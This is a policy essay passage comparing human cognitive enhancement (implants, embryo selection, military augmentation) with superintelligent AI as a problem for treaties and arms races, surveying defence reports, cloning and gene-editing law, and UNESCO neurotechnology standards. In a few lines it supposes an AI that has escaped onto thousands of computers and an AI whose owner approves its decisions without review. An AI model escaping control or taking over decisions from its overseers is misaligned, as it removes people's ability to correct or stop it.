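Even a perfect link between brain and computer might not help much. If a physicist spends a quarter of her working day getting words into and out of her computer, an instant connection would let her do at most a third more work, since the rest of her work would take as long as before.

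But the estimate measures speed, which isn't the same as intelligence. Einstein writing a paper and a secretary retyping it would both score about 10 bits a second. An implant, drug or genetic change that gave people better memories or judgement could matter a great deal without raising that figure. Zheng and Meister's work is therefore a strong objection to Musk's reason for enhancing people, but a weak one to enhancement in general.

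### Soldiers, wolves and elites

McIntosh (2010), in *The Transhuman Security Dilemma*, argues that states will enhance people, as they buy weapons, out of fear of what a rival may be doing. McIntosh also expects companies to sell enhancements for profit and people to buy them because they enjoy being stronger or cleverer. "In a world of sheep, the wolves rule," McIntosh writes, so even if every country could make its citizens gentler, any that did would be vulnerable to one that didn't.

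He thinks regulation is almost certain to fail. Patients could travel to countries with lax rules, as money moves to tax havens, and a ban might create a black market, as drug bans have. He also expects countries to enhance people in different ways, because a dictator would not choose the improvements that citizens would choose for themselves. This gives some support to Faggella's fear of countries steering towards different futures, since a disagreement about values could be built into people's bodies.

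McIntosh describes American military research programmes that aimed to keep soldiers thinking clearly for four to seven days without sleep. Armies have long used simpler enhancements, such as the amphetamines that American pilots took on long missions. Those drugs wear off and any country can make them, so they never threatened the balance of power.

Governments have since written about more ambitious plans. In *Human Augmentation – The Dawn of a New Paradigm* (2021), the British Ministry of Defence and the German armed forces' planning office advised commanders to think of the person as a platform, like a vehicle or a ship. They warned that national interest, rather than ethical arguments, might decide whether countries adopt augmentation, because those that refused it could lose influence and security to those that accepted it. This is almost exactly McIntosh's dilemma, described by officials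 who would have to act on it.

A US Defense Department study group similarly concluded in *Cyborg Soldier 2050* (2019) that direct two-way links between soldiers' brains and machines could be feasible by 2050, and might let soldiers control drones or communicate with each other. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had already announced a programme to build non-surgical links of this kind for healthy service members. France's military ethics committee approved research on augmented soldiers in 2020, but objected to changes that would weaken a soldier's free will or make it harder to return to civilian life.

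There is less evidence about China. In 2021 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to a group of Chinese military medical institutes, partly over "purported brain-control weaponry", but published little to support the charge. Chinese government guidelines from 2024 allow some strictly supervised research on BCIs that improve attention or memory in healthy people.

These documents show that officials take enhancement seriously and worry about falling behind, but none describes an army that has better soldiers because of brain implants.

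Nayef Al-Rodhan, whom Faggella cites on human selfishness, worries more about what enhanced people would do to everyone else in their own country. In *A Neurophilosophy of Two Technological Game-Changers* (2020), he suggests that synthetic biology, which designs living systems not found in nature, might one day produce a biological superintelligence. He argues that power is addictive because dominating others releases rewarding chemicals in the brain, so an enhanced elite would put keeping power above everything else. It would also be better than today's elites at manipulating the public and removing checks on its rule.

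He adds that political equality depends on conventions that people accept partly because nobody is vastly superior to anyone else. Aristotle was wrong to think that some humans are naturally fit to rule others, but genetic engineers could make it true. Al-Rodhan asks what a social contract could offer someone who was far superior to its other members.

McIntosh's argument from chemistry doesn't show that clever people want power more than others do, and plenty of very clever people have no interest in it. His question about the social contract is harder to answer. Liberals reply that equal rights have never required equal abilities, and that courts already give a genius and a fool the same protection. McIntosh answers that this might work within a liberal society, but the world as a whole is not one.

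Al-Rodhan wants scientists, ethicists, civil society groups and policymakers to agree on ethical and safety standards before the technology goes further. He judges standards by whether they protect human dignity, which for him includes needs such as security, justice and opportunity. Most governments could accept that list in principle, but they would find it much harder to agree on whether a particular implant threatens or increases dignity.

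### Why people are harder to multiply

If a rival's enhanced engineers could design weapons that nobody else understood, a government would have as much reason to be afraid as if AI had designed them. To that extent the argument from domination applies to both technologies. But they differ in ways that matter to a treaty and to a war:

| | AI | Enhanced people |
|---|---|---|
| Time to a better version | Months | Years for an implant, decades for inherited changes |
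| Making another one | Copy a file and find the chips to run it | Operate again, or raise another child |
| What inspectors look for | Chips, buildings and power use | Implants or altered genes inside people |
| What a government can do about one it fears | Switch it off or delete it | Very little without violating someone's rights |

Because human enhancements are hard to copy, a country would have to enhance many people to increase its research output substantially. Suppose it has a million researchers and an implant makes each recipient 30% more productive, which is far beyond anything yet achieved. Operating on 10,000 of them would raise the country's research output by only 0.3%. To raise it by 10%, surgeons would have to operate on about 333,000. A hundred surgical teams, each doing two operations a day for 250 days a year, would need almost seven years. An AI company with spare chips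 could add researchers the same afternoon by running more copies of its model.

Liu reports that China's BCI companies raised 9.37 billion yuan (roughly $1.3 billion) between 2013 and May 2026. Stargate, the American AI data-centre project, has an announced budget several hundred times as large, so investors evidently expect more from AI than from BCIs.

Inherited enhancement would be slower still. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos with the genetic tests of the time would raise a child's IQ by about 2.5 points on average. If every child in a country gained that much, the change would be hard to notice in any one of them. But assuming the usual bell curve, the share of people with an IQ above 145 would rise by about 70%, from 0.135% to 0.23%. That might give the country a real advantage in science, but its rivals would have some 25 years to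 respond while the children grew up.

So domination through enhancement would probably come slowly, if it came at all. A government that saw a rival's implants working would have time to copy them, buy them or negotiate, and would have little reason to attack within weeks. The rough equality Hobbes described would also last longer, because an enhanced person still has to sleep and can still be killed by a few ordinary people working together. The danger is greater for poor countries that could never afford the technology, and for poor people in rich countries. Uploaded minds would be an exception to most of this, because they would be files that their owners could copy. For a treaty, they would be much more like AI than like people with implants.

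A small enhancement programme could be very hard to find. Inspectors can use satellite images to look for large data centres, but a clinic that operates on a thousand officers looks like any other clinic. An X-ray would reveal an implant's electronics, and a genetic test of parents and child might reveal an altered gene. But governments would have to force people to undergo these tests, which would be much more intrusive than inspecting a building. The seven-year national programme would be easier to notice because so many surgeons, patients and relatives would know about it.

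Enforcement would raise worse problems. Xing and colleagues report that one patient in the Netherlands used an implant at home for almost seven years, and for more than three of them it was her only way to start a conversation. Some proposals for AI would let inspectors disable chips remotely, and the same power over implants could leave people like her unable to start a conversation. Enhanced children would be even less responsible for their enhancements, since they never chose to be altered, and they would be entitled to the same rights as everyone else.

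Enhanced people may themselves need protection. McIntosh imagines an army that removes its soldiers' inhibitions against killing and then hesitates to let them go home. A ban on ordering soldiers to accept brain implants would both protect individuals and slow an arms race.

### One binding treaty and several declarations

Few international rules cover enhancement, and of the best-known texts, only the Council of Europe's 1997 Oviedo Convention is legally binding. It permits changes to human genes only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and forbids changes intended to alter a patient's descendants. About 30 European countries have ratified it. Britain, Germany, the United States and China have not, so most of the countries best able to enhance people are outside it. The convention also has no specific rules on brain implants.

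In 2002 the American legal scholars George Annas and Lori Andrews, with their colleague Rosario Isasi, proposed a worldwide treaty on human cloning and inheritable genetic changes. Countries that joined would have had to ban starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo or one whose genes had been deliberately altered. In a passage that McIntosh quotes, the three feared that posthumans would see ordinary people as "fit for slavery or slaughter", and that ordinary people might kill the posthumans first. They called this a "predictable potential for genocide".

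That prediction depends on the two groups seeing each other as separate species, which would take far larger changes than parents can make by choosing among embryos. The proposal never became a treaty, and it would not have covered embryo selection, which alters no genes, or implants, which are not inherited.

Governments came closer to a treaty on cloning. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a United Nations treaty to ban the cloning of babies, which hardly any government wanted to allow. But the United States, Costa Rica and others insisted on also banning the cloning of embryos for medical research, while Britain, China and others wanted to permit it. After four years the General Assembly gave up on the treaty and instead adopted a nonbinding declaration against all forms of human cloning that are incompatible with human dignity, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions.

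The two sides could have banned what they both opposed. They failed because they also tried to settle when human life begins to deserve protection, and they had no hope of agreeing on that. Negotiators on superhuman intelligence could easily repeat the mistake by tying a limit on dangerous systems to a statement about what humans ought to become.

UNESCO's member states adopted the first global standard on neurotechnology in November 2025. It recommends that governments protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, require proper consent, and take special care with children and with employers' monitoring of workers' brains. The standard is not legally binding, and the United States is due to leave UNESCO at the end of this month. The standard could still influence national laws, as UNESCO's earlier declarations on bioethics have done, but it does not give inspectors access to military laboratories.

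National laws have had more effect. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. The experiment became public only afterwards, which fits McIntosh's warning that people will ignore the rules. But a Chinese court sent He to prison for three years, and China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos. No government is known to have responded with a programme of its own. McIntosh's prediction that regulation was almost certain to fail now looks too confident, though one case cannot prove that regulation works.

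### Would enhancing people be safer than building superintelligence?

Some people who fear AI would rather make humans smarter. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has suggested that the world stop building more powerful AI and enhance human intelligence instead, so that smarter researchers could work out how to build superintelligence safely.

There are good reasons for this view. An enhanced person would start with a human brain and a human upbringing, and other people have long experience of judging human motives. Doctors would enhance a few people first and could stop if something went wrong. Nobody could copy an enhanced person a million times overnight. A person who became dangerous could go on trial, which is hard to imagine for a machine that had escaped onto thousands of computers.

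But familiar minds can still be dangerous. Stalin had a human brain and a human upbringing, and a cleverer Stalin would have been worse. Changes large enough to produce a superintelligent human might also alter the motives that make people predictable. Enhanced researchers might use their abilities to build AI faster, particularly if they worked for a government that wanted to win the race.

Musk's version, in which people merge with AI, has a different weakness, because a human partner who contributes 10 bits a second would be by far the slowest part. Suppose an AI plans a company's work and sends its owner each decision through an implant for approval. The company falls behind its competitors if she stops to consider each one, but she is no longer in charge if she approves whatever the AI suggests. Zheng and Meister expect machines eventually to take over fields such as driving, and think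 humans should then stay out of them, "just as snails should avoid the highways".

The greatest difficulty with enhancement is that it is slow. If parents chose an embryo for intelligence next year, the child would be ready to start a research career in the early 2050s. Implants could help adults sooner, but so far none has made a healthy person more intelligent. Meanwhile, AI companies release better models every few months. Enhancement could therefore replace superintelligence only if governments kept companies from building superintelligence for decades.
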